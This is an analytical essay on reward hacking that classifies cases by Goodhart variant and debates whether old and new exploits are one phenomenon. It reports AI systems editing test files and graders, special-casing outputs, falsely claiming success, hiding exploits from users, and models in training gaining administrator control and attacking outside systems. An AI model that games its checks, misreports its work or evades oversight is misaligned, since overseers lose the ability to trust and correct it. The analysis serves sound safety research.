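In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true value plus some error, so anyone who picks the highest score is partly picking a lucky error. Suppose that the true quality of an output and the grader's error both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The expected quality of an output that scores x is then

x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

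If the two variances are equal, an output that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, because on average half the score comes from quality and half from error. If the error has three times the variance, the expected quality is only 1. An output that scores 6 is still better on average than one that scores 4, so it makes sense to choose the highest-scoring output, but not to treat its score as its true quality. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this the most benign of the four variants and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever a proxy is imperfect. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that it isn't really Goodhart's law.

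In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but not in the unusual ones that heavy optimisation reaches. Height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The fitted formula may be too simple, with errors too small to notice in the observed range, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate because they involve a sharp change. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues saw as their networks grew look like extremal failures.

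In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but acting on the proxy does not advance the goal. An example is a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several places where someone might intervene. They call it metric manipulation when someone changes the measure directly, as when a teacher alters students' marks. A teacher could also intervene between the goal and the measure, for example by dictating the exam answers, so that the marks no longer depend on what the students know.

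In adversarial Goodhart, an agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure breaks the relationship between the measure and that person's goal. For example, an aspiring basketball professional may lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "adversarial misalignment" for an agent that already has different goals and acts knowing how someone will use the measure. They call it a cobra effect when the user of the measure created the incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

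### How Gao and colleagues read their curves

Gao and colleagues used the same scheme to interpret their experiments on reward models. If a reward model's only flaw were normally distributed error, the true score would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly, and at half the speed if the error and the true score had equal variance. They therefore take the difference between the slope of the proxy score and the constant α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of β, which makes the curve turn down, to extremal Goodhart, as the language model moves towards text unlike the reward model's training data.

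Their example of an extremal failure is length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. Length can also illustrate a causal failure. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a model that pads its answers makes them longer but no more informative. Gao and colleagues expect causal failures to look much like regressional ones in their data, so one cannot tell the two apart from the curves.

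On this reading, fresh feedback should help with extremal failures but not with regressional ones, because their formula for retraining the reward model in k stages adds a gain that depends on β and leaves the α term unchanged.

The assignment of α and β is an interpretation based on indirect evidence. It relies on the proxy score rising linearly with distance, but Gao and colleagues could not fit a straight line well to the proxy scores. They also acknowledge that a falling true score could mean that the errors don't follow the distribution they assumed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

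To see why large errors matter, suppose that true quality is normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, and that a grader is exact except for a bug that adds 10 points to one output in a hundred. An output that scores 3 almost certainly has a quality of 3. An output that scores 10 is almost certainly an ordinary one that triggered the bug, so its expected quality is about zero. This could be described as regressional Goodhart with an unusual kind of error or as extremal Goodhart with a change of regime at high scores, so the boundary between the two is partly a choice of description.

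Gao and colleagues say they expected no adversarial Goodhart, which they describe as the policy actively manipulating the proxy, because their models were not powerful enough.

### The cases in a table

| Case | Closest variant | Reason | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CoastRunners boat | Extremal | Points track progress for players who are trying to finish, and circling is outside that range | Adversarial, if a trained agent counts as an agent pursuing points |
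| GenProg's median patch | Regressional | Six passed tests are an imperfect sign of a correct program, and the search kept a lucky one | Extremal, since random edits produce programs that no student would write |
| Deleted answer files in program repair | Causal | The missing files raised the score and the program was still broken | Extremal, since the grader misbehaved only in an unusual state |
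| Overoptimised summaries | Regressional, then extremal | Training first favours the judge's errors, then reaches text the judge never learned to score | Causal, where length accompanies quality without producing it |
| Special-casing by coding agents | Causal | The code supplies the outputs the tests look at and does not solve the problem | Adversarial, if the model means to satisfy the tests at the user's expense |
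| Grader tampering by o3 | Causal and adversarial | The agent sets the score directly, against the evaluator's purpose | Causal only, if it is a habit from training |
| False success claims | None, unless somebody grades the claim | The claim changes what the user believes, and there may be no score | Adversarial, if the agent chooses the claim for its effect on the reader |

The boat fits extremal Goodhart well because points had been a fair measure of racing among people who wanted to win. *AI Finds A Way* argues that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or the track had lacked a lagoon. It reports a similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemies' shields regenerate, and the agents learned to let the shields recover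 and damage them again instead of finishing off the enemies.

The remedies for each variant offer a rough check on the classification. Better measures should reduce a regressional failure. Long and Rinard's patch counts fit this, since wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by much less for PHP, which had far more tests. *Goodhart Taxonomy* also recommends a second measure whose errors are independent of the first, such as data set aside for testing. Smith and colleagues used held-out tests in this way, and the tests exposed the faults in the median patch.

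A special-cased program also passes the visible tests and fails others. The median patch matched the tests by chance, after a search through many candidates, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's area function checked for the formulas in the tests and returned the expected numbers. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, it acted on a link between solving the problem and passing the tests, like the teacher who dictates the answers.

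*Goodhart Taxonomy* says that causal Goodhart cannot occur when somebody chooses between algorithms by their performance on test inputs, because the choice does not affect the performance. This holds for finished programs that cannot alter their tests. But a coding agent can often read the tests before it writes the program, and one program in the repair experiments deleted the answer files. The reasoning does not cover these cases, because the agent and the program could each affect their own measured performance.

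### Is an edited grader causal or adversarial?

Manheim and Garrabrant nearly settle this in a footnote to their example of the teacher who alters marks. They class the case as causal, assuming the teacher is the one using the marks to pursue a goal. If the teacher is instead an agent working under somebody else's measure, they class it as adversarial. In their ordinary cobra effect, an agent produces a causal failure, which can include manipulating the metric, in response to an incentive that someone else set up.

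"Causal" describes how the score diverged from the goal, and "adversarial" describes who made it diverge. When o3 replaced the function that judged its work, the mechanism was causal, and if o3 counts as an agent with its own aims in the task, the failure was also adversarial. The program that deleted the answer files used much the same mechanism, but only the researchers in that experiment had aims of their own.

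An edited grader can also leave the score more accurate than before. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine of the programming problems whose faulty tests Gabor and colleagues had identified, and counted any edit to the test files as reward hacking. Models edited the test files in 95 of 1,440 runs. In 70 of those 95 runs, the submitted program was correct, and in 10 it was wrong but passed because of the edit. In the other 15, either the tests still caught a wrong program or Gomez could not classify the run.

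In the 70 runs, the agent manipulated the metric but deserved the pass it recorded. This is hard to call a Goodhart effect under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, since the measure and the goal ended up in agreement. Someone who relies on the tests still has reason to object, because the agent disclosed the edit in its submitted answer in only 2 of the 70 runs. The counts are also weak evidence about models in general, because two Gemini models made 85 of the 95 edits.

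### Whether "adversarial" requires a goal of the model's own

In adversarial misalignment, the agent has a goal that the user of the measure doesn't know about or underestimates. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the extreme example of an AI that does what people want while it is too weak to take over, then pursues something else once it is strong enough. None of the cases in the table shows this.

A cobra effect can occur even if the agent starts with no goal of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the user's metric. The formula still applies if the old goal is empty, and the agent then pursues only the metric. Training by reward could produce such an agent, with no hidden aim for the developer to discover.

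A 2020 experiment described in *AI Finds A Way* shows that conflicting objectives can be enough to cause this kind of failure, even in programs that no one would credit with intentions. The researchers gave the programs conflicting objectives through a method called PAIRED, in which one program designs practice tasks for two learning agents and gets more reward the further one of them, its partner, outscores the other. The gap in scores was a proxy for how much the weaker agent still had to learn. When the researchers tried the method on a simulated robot, the designer appeared to tell the two agents apart, pushing harder on the weaker agent's joints and making things easy for its partner. The researchers never fully established how it did this.

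Under this reading, almost every case counts as adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a cobra effect that involves no causal meddling, in which an agent pursuing the metric pushes it into an extremal failure. If a reinforcement learning agent counts as pursuing its points, the boat fits that description, and the adversarial label no longer separates it from o3.

Gao and colleagues' phrase about "actively" manipulating the proxy suggests a narrower test. "Actively" could be defined to mean that a system's behaviour depends on what it takes the measure to be, as distinct from the task. Højmark and colleagues measured something close to this when they gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader. By that standard, the late stage of the o3 run counts as adversarial, while the boat and GenProg do not. A model that had merely learned to end its program early would not count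 either, even though it tampers with its grader. The adversarial label therefore requires a system to have some representation of its grader, but not a goal of its own.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looks for such a model of the grader inside the network. It trains language models on programming problems without showing them the tests or describing the three holes in the grading program, and presents their internalisation of the proxy reward as a learned precursor to reward hacking. If this holds for larger systems, researchers could look for the precursor directly, and finding it would be better evidence than an edited test file.

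### Classifications made for coding agents

The four Goodhart variants are not defined in terms of tests or files. Researchers have since proposed schemes for classifying language models' exploits, mostly by what the model exploits.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe four levels of reward hacking. From lowest to highest, a model may exploit surface features that a judge likes, such as length; produce reasoning that only looks like a route to the answer; manipulate the judge itself; or alter the environment through which people observe its work. They put test rewriting at the environment level and say that exploits escalate through the levels as models become more capable. Two cases weaken that claim a little. Their table also puts camera-angle tricks at the environment level, and the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp its object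 used one in 2017, while the goblins of 2025 and 2026 belong at the lowest level.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) separates exploiting a learned reward, exploiting the visible tests, manipulating the environment where the tests run, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. This fits the coding cases better because it puts special-casing and grader tampering in different groups, and an auditor can usually tell them apart from the transcript without knowing the model's goal.

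Gomez's results suggest the difference matters in practice. With no intervention, the models hard-coded answers in 50 of 360 runs and edited the test files in 35. When they had both a written policy against cheating and a tool for reporting faulty tests, hard-coding fell to 4 runs, but test editing fell only to 15. The same two Gemini models produced all the remaining cases, so the uneven drop may reflect those models more than the two kinds of cheating.

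*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Microsoft, uses the most detailed scheme, with 17 codes applied to 2,499 runs of a small coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. One code covers narrow special cases, such as a branch that sends matrices with five or more rows to a different method because the example in the bug report began to fail at five rows. Others cover fetching the published fix, weakening a test, and changing how the tests run.

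The scheme also records separately whether a behaviour was present and whether it could have changed the score. An agent that weakens a test which the grader later overwrites has attempted a hack, but the attempt has no effect on the score. The four Goodhart variants don't cover such attempts, because they describe cases where the relationship between the proxy and the goal has already broken down. When an agent claims that tests passed without having seen them pass, Kim and colleagues record this under honest reporting, a category that cannot by itself make a run count as a hack. That supports leaving false success claims out of the Goodhart scheme unless the agent's report is itself scored.

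In *FrogNano*, simple rules flagged 546 runs, and a language-model judge confirmed 31 of them, or about 1.2% of all runs. But the paper also reports a 3.07% rate of attempted hacking, which would be about 77 runs. It says that no attempt succeeded, although it describes the hack in its worked example as effective.

### Whether the variants changed over time

The table doesn't show a steady progression. Program repair produced causal failures years before the boat produced an extremal one, and the simulated hand produced another causal failure in 2017 by changing what its raters could see. Regressional failures occurred throughout the period. StarCraft agents first exploited the reward for shield damage. After the researchers fixed it, the agents found a way to break the simulator, and *AI Finds A Way* mentions no gain in capability between the two exploits.

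Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture that beyond some threshold of capability, an agent stops gaming its evaluation from within and begins to degrade the evaluation itself. They name the stage beyond the threshold after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who warned that people corrupt the indicators used to judge them. As a claim about behaviour, the conjecture is hard to reconcile with the repair experiments, where very simple programs degraded their evaluation by accident. It is more plausible as a claim about agents that degrade the evaluation because they understand what it does. Wang and Huang offer only a partial formal analysis, and their model can't identify which agents have this understanding, because it treats an agent as if it maximised an objective, whether or not it has one.

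They also explain how a shift could occur without such a threshold. They assume that each tool an agent can use adds at least one quality worth checking, and that pairs of tools that interact add more. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 things to check and 20 tools create 210. A developer who runs five checks per tool covers 91% of them with 10 tools but only 48% with 20. An agent with more tools therefore has more unchecked qualities to exploit, regardless of how well it understands its grader. Some of those tools also give the agent access to the grader's files, which the boat did not have.

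Evidence that a system distinguishes the measure from the task seems to have become more common. There is none for the boat or GenProg, and Gao and colleagues did not expect it of their models. For o3, the evidence comes from its answers to METR and the experiments on its training run. This change concerns adversarial failures, while the causal mechanism of the most striking exploits stayed much the same. It also means that the kind of Goodhart failure can't be identified from the exploit alone. A program that calls an early exit to skip its tests could come from a blind search, a trained habit or a plan to satisfy a known grader. In the first two cases, closing the loophole may be enough.

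The third is harder to repair, since an agent that works out what each grader checks can look for another gap after each fix. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the measure secret from such an agent, as held-out tests and private benchmarks do, but expresses doubt that this would work against a system much more capable than the people hiding the measure.

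## The arguments for one phenomenon and for two

Whether the boat's circling and a coding agent's exploits are one phenomenon depends on what they must have in common. They could share a formal structure, in which a score rises while what people wanted does not. They could share a cause, if reward strengthened both behaviours in the same way during training. Or the same kind of process inside the system could produce both, so that o3 took the correct answer from METR's scoring program for much the same reason that the boat turned back towards its targets.

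Two cases can match on one of these without matching on the others. One program that GenProg produced deleted the files holding the correct answers, and o3 replaced the function that scored its work. Both got a high score without doing the task, so the exploits share a structure. But GenProg kept no memory from one bug to the next, so it could not develop a tendency to cheat.

### The case for one phenomenon

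The broadest argument for one phenomenon is that a single definition fits every case. The definition from Skalse and colleagues requires only a proxy, a true reward and a set of policies, regardless of how a system arrives at a policy or what it knows. The boat, a flattering chatbot and a special-cased program all fit once somebody names the two rewards. But almost everything else fits too, because the paper proves that nearly any proxy is hackable if policies can be random. Sharing this definition is therefore weak evidence that two cases have anything else in common. The definition also fits METR's evaluations only loosely. Skalse and colleagues describe optimising a proxy as a search, such as gradient descent, that produces one policy after another, but o3's weights stayed fixed while METR tested it.

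A second argument is that optimising a proxy causes trouble in any system. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted gridworlds that Leike and colleagues had used in 2017 to test much simpler agents. The adapted versions produced reward hacking on demand in language models, which the paper calls "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models". This is good evidence that the old failure also occurs in new systems, but weaker evidence that newer exploits, such as replacing a scoring function, are the same failure, because the researchers chose environments built to show the old one.

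Rogero describes a single progression, "from straightforward exploits, to deliberate cheating, to coordinated autonomous cyberattacks". The stages are linked because training strengthens whatever cheating succeeds, which Rogero calls almost tautologically true. Rogero's recent example comes from OpenAI, where models in training exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. OpenAI closed the holes and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face. The sequence fits Rogero's account, but it doesn't show how much was due to reward and how much to the models' growing ability.

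The exploits also change in character over the progression. Rogero writes that early algorithms found theirs "more or less by accident" and that many of this year's look deliberate. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* makes a similar case, partly from METR's fine-tuning task, in which OpenAI's o1-preview copied the reference model and added random noise to the weights to simulate training. The noise's only apparent purpose was to make the copy look like real work, and the boat did nothing comparable. Rogero's survey also includes the pneumonia models, which were trained without reinforcement learning, so the cause that links the later stages does not cover all of its examples.

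### The case for two

METR accepts that limited ability could explain the older exploits. The CoastRunners agent had no general knowledge of its game, so it could not have known that it was cheating. Language models can explain why such behaviour is undesirable and say that they would never do it, but some do it anyway. METR concludes that they "seem misaligned with the user's goals". METR also compared o3's private reasoning with its visible messages. OpenAI ran METR's classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries and returned the 15 most suspicious and ten chosen at random. In the flagged cases, the private reasoning closely resembled what o3 had said about its exploits in visible messages.

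But o3 also reliably judged some of its exploits to be what the user wanted. By METR's criterion, those exploits belong with the boat's circling, so o3 shows both phenomena.

Another difference is that language models cheat on evaluations that give no reward, but this difference is smaller than it looks, because the boat would also have kept circling after training, when points no longer changed its network. The new feature is that o3 cheated on tasks it had not trained on. OpenAI gives an example of a model guessing how a test about falsified logs might score its answer. The model's reasoning mentions both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", and OpenAI says this makes it unclear which one the model is thinking about. If a model does not separate the two, it has little reason to behave differently when there is no reward.

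Training a language model to cheat can also change its behaviour in other settings, as *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found with GPT-4o. The boat-racing agent could not have shown this effect because it could act only in its game.

Language models also misreport what they did. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that cheat on very difficult tasks, do not make this clear in their output, and typically don't mention it even in further work on the same project. Supporters of the one-phenomenon view can reply that a report is another output that somebody may score, so if graders reward reports that sound successful, a false report also exploits a proxy. The simulated hand of 2017 also misled its raters, without making any statement.

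### Whether awareness guides the cheating

METR asked o3 whether its plan fitted the user's intention only after o3 had made the plan. Its "no" shows that it could recognise the plan as unintended, but not that this knowledge influenced the planning, which would require that o3 would have planned differently without it.

METR's experiment with different prompts is a rough test of this. Telling o3 to use only intended methods hardly changed how often it cheated. Either o3 already knew what the user wanted and ignored it, or that knowledge did not affect its choice. Neither supports the idea that o3 cheated because it understood the user's intention, though the first is more worrying.

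*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Two judges agreed that 681 runs contained reward hacking, and a language model then classified the comments the agents wrote in those runs. In 291 runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113, or about one in six, it questioned whether the method was valid and submitted it anyway. These 113 runs come closest to METR's picture of a model that knows better. Rogero cites Thaman's finding that 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving. The *BAITBENCH* figures cover only runs that cheated, so they can't show whether an agent that doubts a shortcut is less likely to take it.

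The evidence is better for a different kind of awareness, knowledge of what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues found that changing o3's beliefs about its grader changed its behaviour. They also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude models. A detector that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is evidence of a difference in process, since the boat had no such representation, but it does not show that models are guided by knowing that the user would object.

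Cheating may also depend on an internal state that has little to do with either kind of knowledge. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories, none of them about cheating, to find a pattern of activity that represents a task going badly. In three language models given difficult or impossible programming tasks, this activity rose over the turns before a model cheated. Subtracting a moderate amount of it made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less. In GPT-OSS-20B, the activity distinguished runs that cheated from honest successes but not from honest failures, so in that model it may only reflect failure. If two current language models cheat through different processes, then grouping cases by process would separate the modern cases from one another as well as from the boat.

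### Turner's argument about reward

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target, which puts the dividing line in a different place. On this account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the trained system need not want reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that come before each press, which are about finding and gripping rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button drives its training, but it has no particular reason to go after the button. Højmark and colleagues mention a real case in which a game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin but learned the goal of running to the right instead.

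On this view, training shaped both the boat and coding agents that hard-code answers to do things that had scored well. The boat was not pursuing points, and such a coding agent need not be pursuing a high score. In 2025 Turner grouped such cases as specification gaming and distinguished them from reward optimisation, in which a system pursues the reward signal for its own sake. Turner's argument therefore supports treating most of the boat's and the coding agents' exploits as one phenomenon, and reward optimisation as a second that researchers had rarely or never seen.

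Critics often reply that training selects systems that earn high reward, so it should produce systems that aim for reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people don't care mainly about that. Other critics distinguish the training algorithm, which optimises reward, from the trained system, which may not. This doesn't affect Turner's claim, which is about the trained system. A more serious problem for the claim, as Turner now accepts, is that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about the grader can therefore come before a reward, and training can strengthen them.

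Turner has proposed a demanding test of reward optimisation. Across varied tasks, a system would have to choose, more than 70% of the time, reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. This preference would have to emerge from ordinary training, and the system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. The late o3 model meets part of this test. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise in only 9% of attempts, so it usually gave up the task to do what it thought the grader wanted. But this was one task, and o3 did not interfere with a reward signal. Højmark and colleagues also note that their measure cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim.

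### One cause acting on more capable systems

A middle view is that the cause has stayed the same while the systems have become more capable. Training still strengthens whatever scores well, as it did in 2016. An untrained boat could only drift into the lagoon by chance, whereas a language model starts with ideas about tests, graders and cheating. The best evidence for this view is the o3 run, in which the model's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader as reinforcement learning continued. The same kind of training can therefore change the process that produces the behaviour.

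The view is weaker if much of the cheating has other causes. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that models can learn to cheat from documents about cheating. It also suggests, in what it calls speculation, that sound training may teach a model to be persistent, and that the model then cheats when a task is too hard for it. If so, training on perfectly scored tasks would not prevent this kind of cheating.

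One model may also show two kinds of behaviour. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex stays the same whatever the model learns about its situation. For example, Claude Fable 5 can explain why one of its writing habits annoys a user and still find it very hard to stop. Flexible pursuit adapts, as when an agent tries one way into a system, fails, and uses what it learned to choose another. nostalgebraist sees almost no cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary work and suggests that models pursue reward flexibly mainly in situations that look like graded exercises. If so, the reflexes resemble the boat's circling, but the flexible pursuit is new.

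This evidence is mostly one person's experience. In the comments, Højmark's co-author Bronson Schoen replies that many users see models cheat during everyday programming. nostalgebraist agrees that this is plausible and says that the main claim is about how behaviour depends on context. Another commenter points out that ordinary sessions are often short and closely supervised, while graded ones are long and unsupervised, so supervision could explain the difference. Researchers could test these explanations by giving models the same long task with and without a visible score.

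### What to call it

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes two names. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" describes a model together with the reward it trained on, so nobody can identify it from behaviour alone. "Task gaming" means cheating on a task set in the prompt. The essay would keep "reward hacking" for the boat and similar cases, and call everything METR reported task gaming. It also cites Steven Byrnes, who had argued that o3's cheating is not reward hacking.

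"Specification gaming" has a similar problem. If a user asks an agent to debug code without cheating and the agent deletes a failing test, it has violated the specification rather than satisfied it too literally. People who prefer one broad term can point to the case of a developer who builds a scored programming exercise that a colleague's model cheats on. It would be odd if the developer had to ask whether the colleague had trained on the score before naming the cheating.

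The essay acknowledges that its distinction becomes less clear for a model that seeks reward, because such a model treats training itself as a task to game. Its author knew of no such model and doubted that one would appear, but the o3 results make this exception harder to dismiss.

nostalgebraist raises the opposite objection, that CoastRunners should not count as reward hacking. Video games often separate the score from progress so that experienced players have something else to aim for. The Touhou games, for example, give points for narrowly avoiding death, which beginners should not attempt. The boat did what its designers had asked, and calling this hacking blames the optimiser for a poorly chosen objective. One commenter replies that the example still shows how a person can be surprised by the result of an objective they set. Another argues that the recent cases are more meaningful,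 because the boat's network was too simple to have any idea of the intended route, whereas language models know which solutions people intend and ignore them.

These critics disagree about which cases the name fits. By the essay's reasoning, it would fit the boat but not METR's cases, while by the last commenter's reasoning it would fit METR's cases better than the boat.

### What each view recommends

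If every case is a failure of a proxy, the main remedy is to improve the proxy. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* calls this the standard story and quotes Anthropic's Sara Price, who says the company's main defence has been "strengthening environments". Developers can also keep the tests where the model cannot read them or control how they run. Rogero agrees that such measures reduce cheating but thinks developers usually can't prevent every form of it, particularly when models that are blocked from cheating one way attack the sandbox or outside systems instead.

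If language models have a separate problem, developers also need to change how the models respond to difficulty. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests making them less determined to appear successful and more willing to admit that a task is too hard. METR thinks more training to follow people's intentions, in more varied settings, might be enough to stop cheating on automatically scored tasks. But it warns against simply penalising the cheating that a monitor catches. It suggests using the monitor to find the loophole and then repairing the scoring function, which is sensible whether there is one phenomenon or two.

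The middle view gives developers a reason to do both, and to repair environments before training has strengthened the exploits. nostalgebraist suggests a simpler measure for people who use the models, which is to avoid showing the models a score. In an informal comparison, Claude models concentrated on loopholes in the scoring when a language-model judge scored each attempt. When they instead read the judge's criteria as a guide to what the user wanted, nostalgebraist thought the results were much better, though the judge may have rated them slightly worse.

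Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest monitoring the internal state that precedes cheating and reducing it when it rises. But when they subtracted too much of it, the agent interpreted failing tests as passing, so it could have falsely reported success without trying to cheat.
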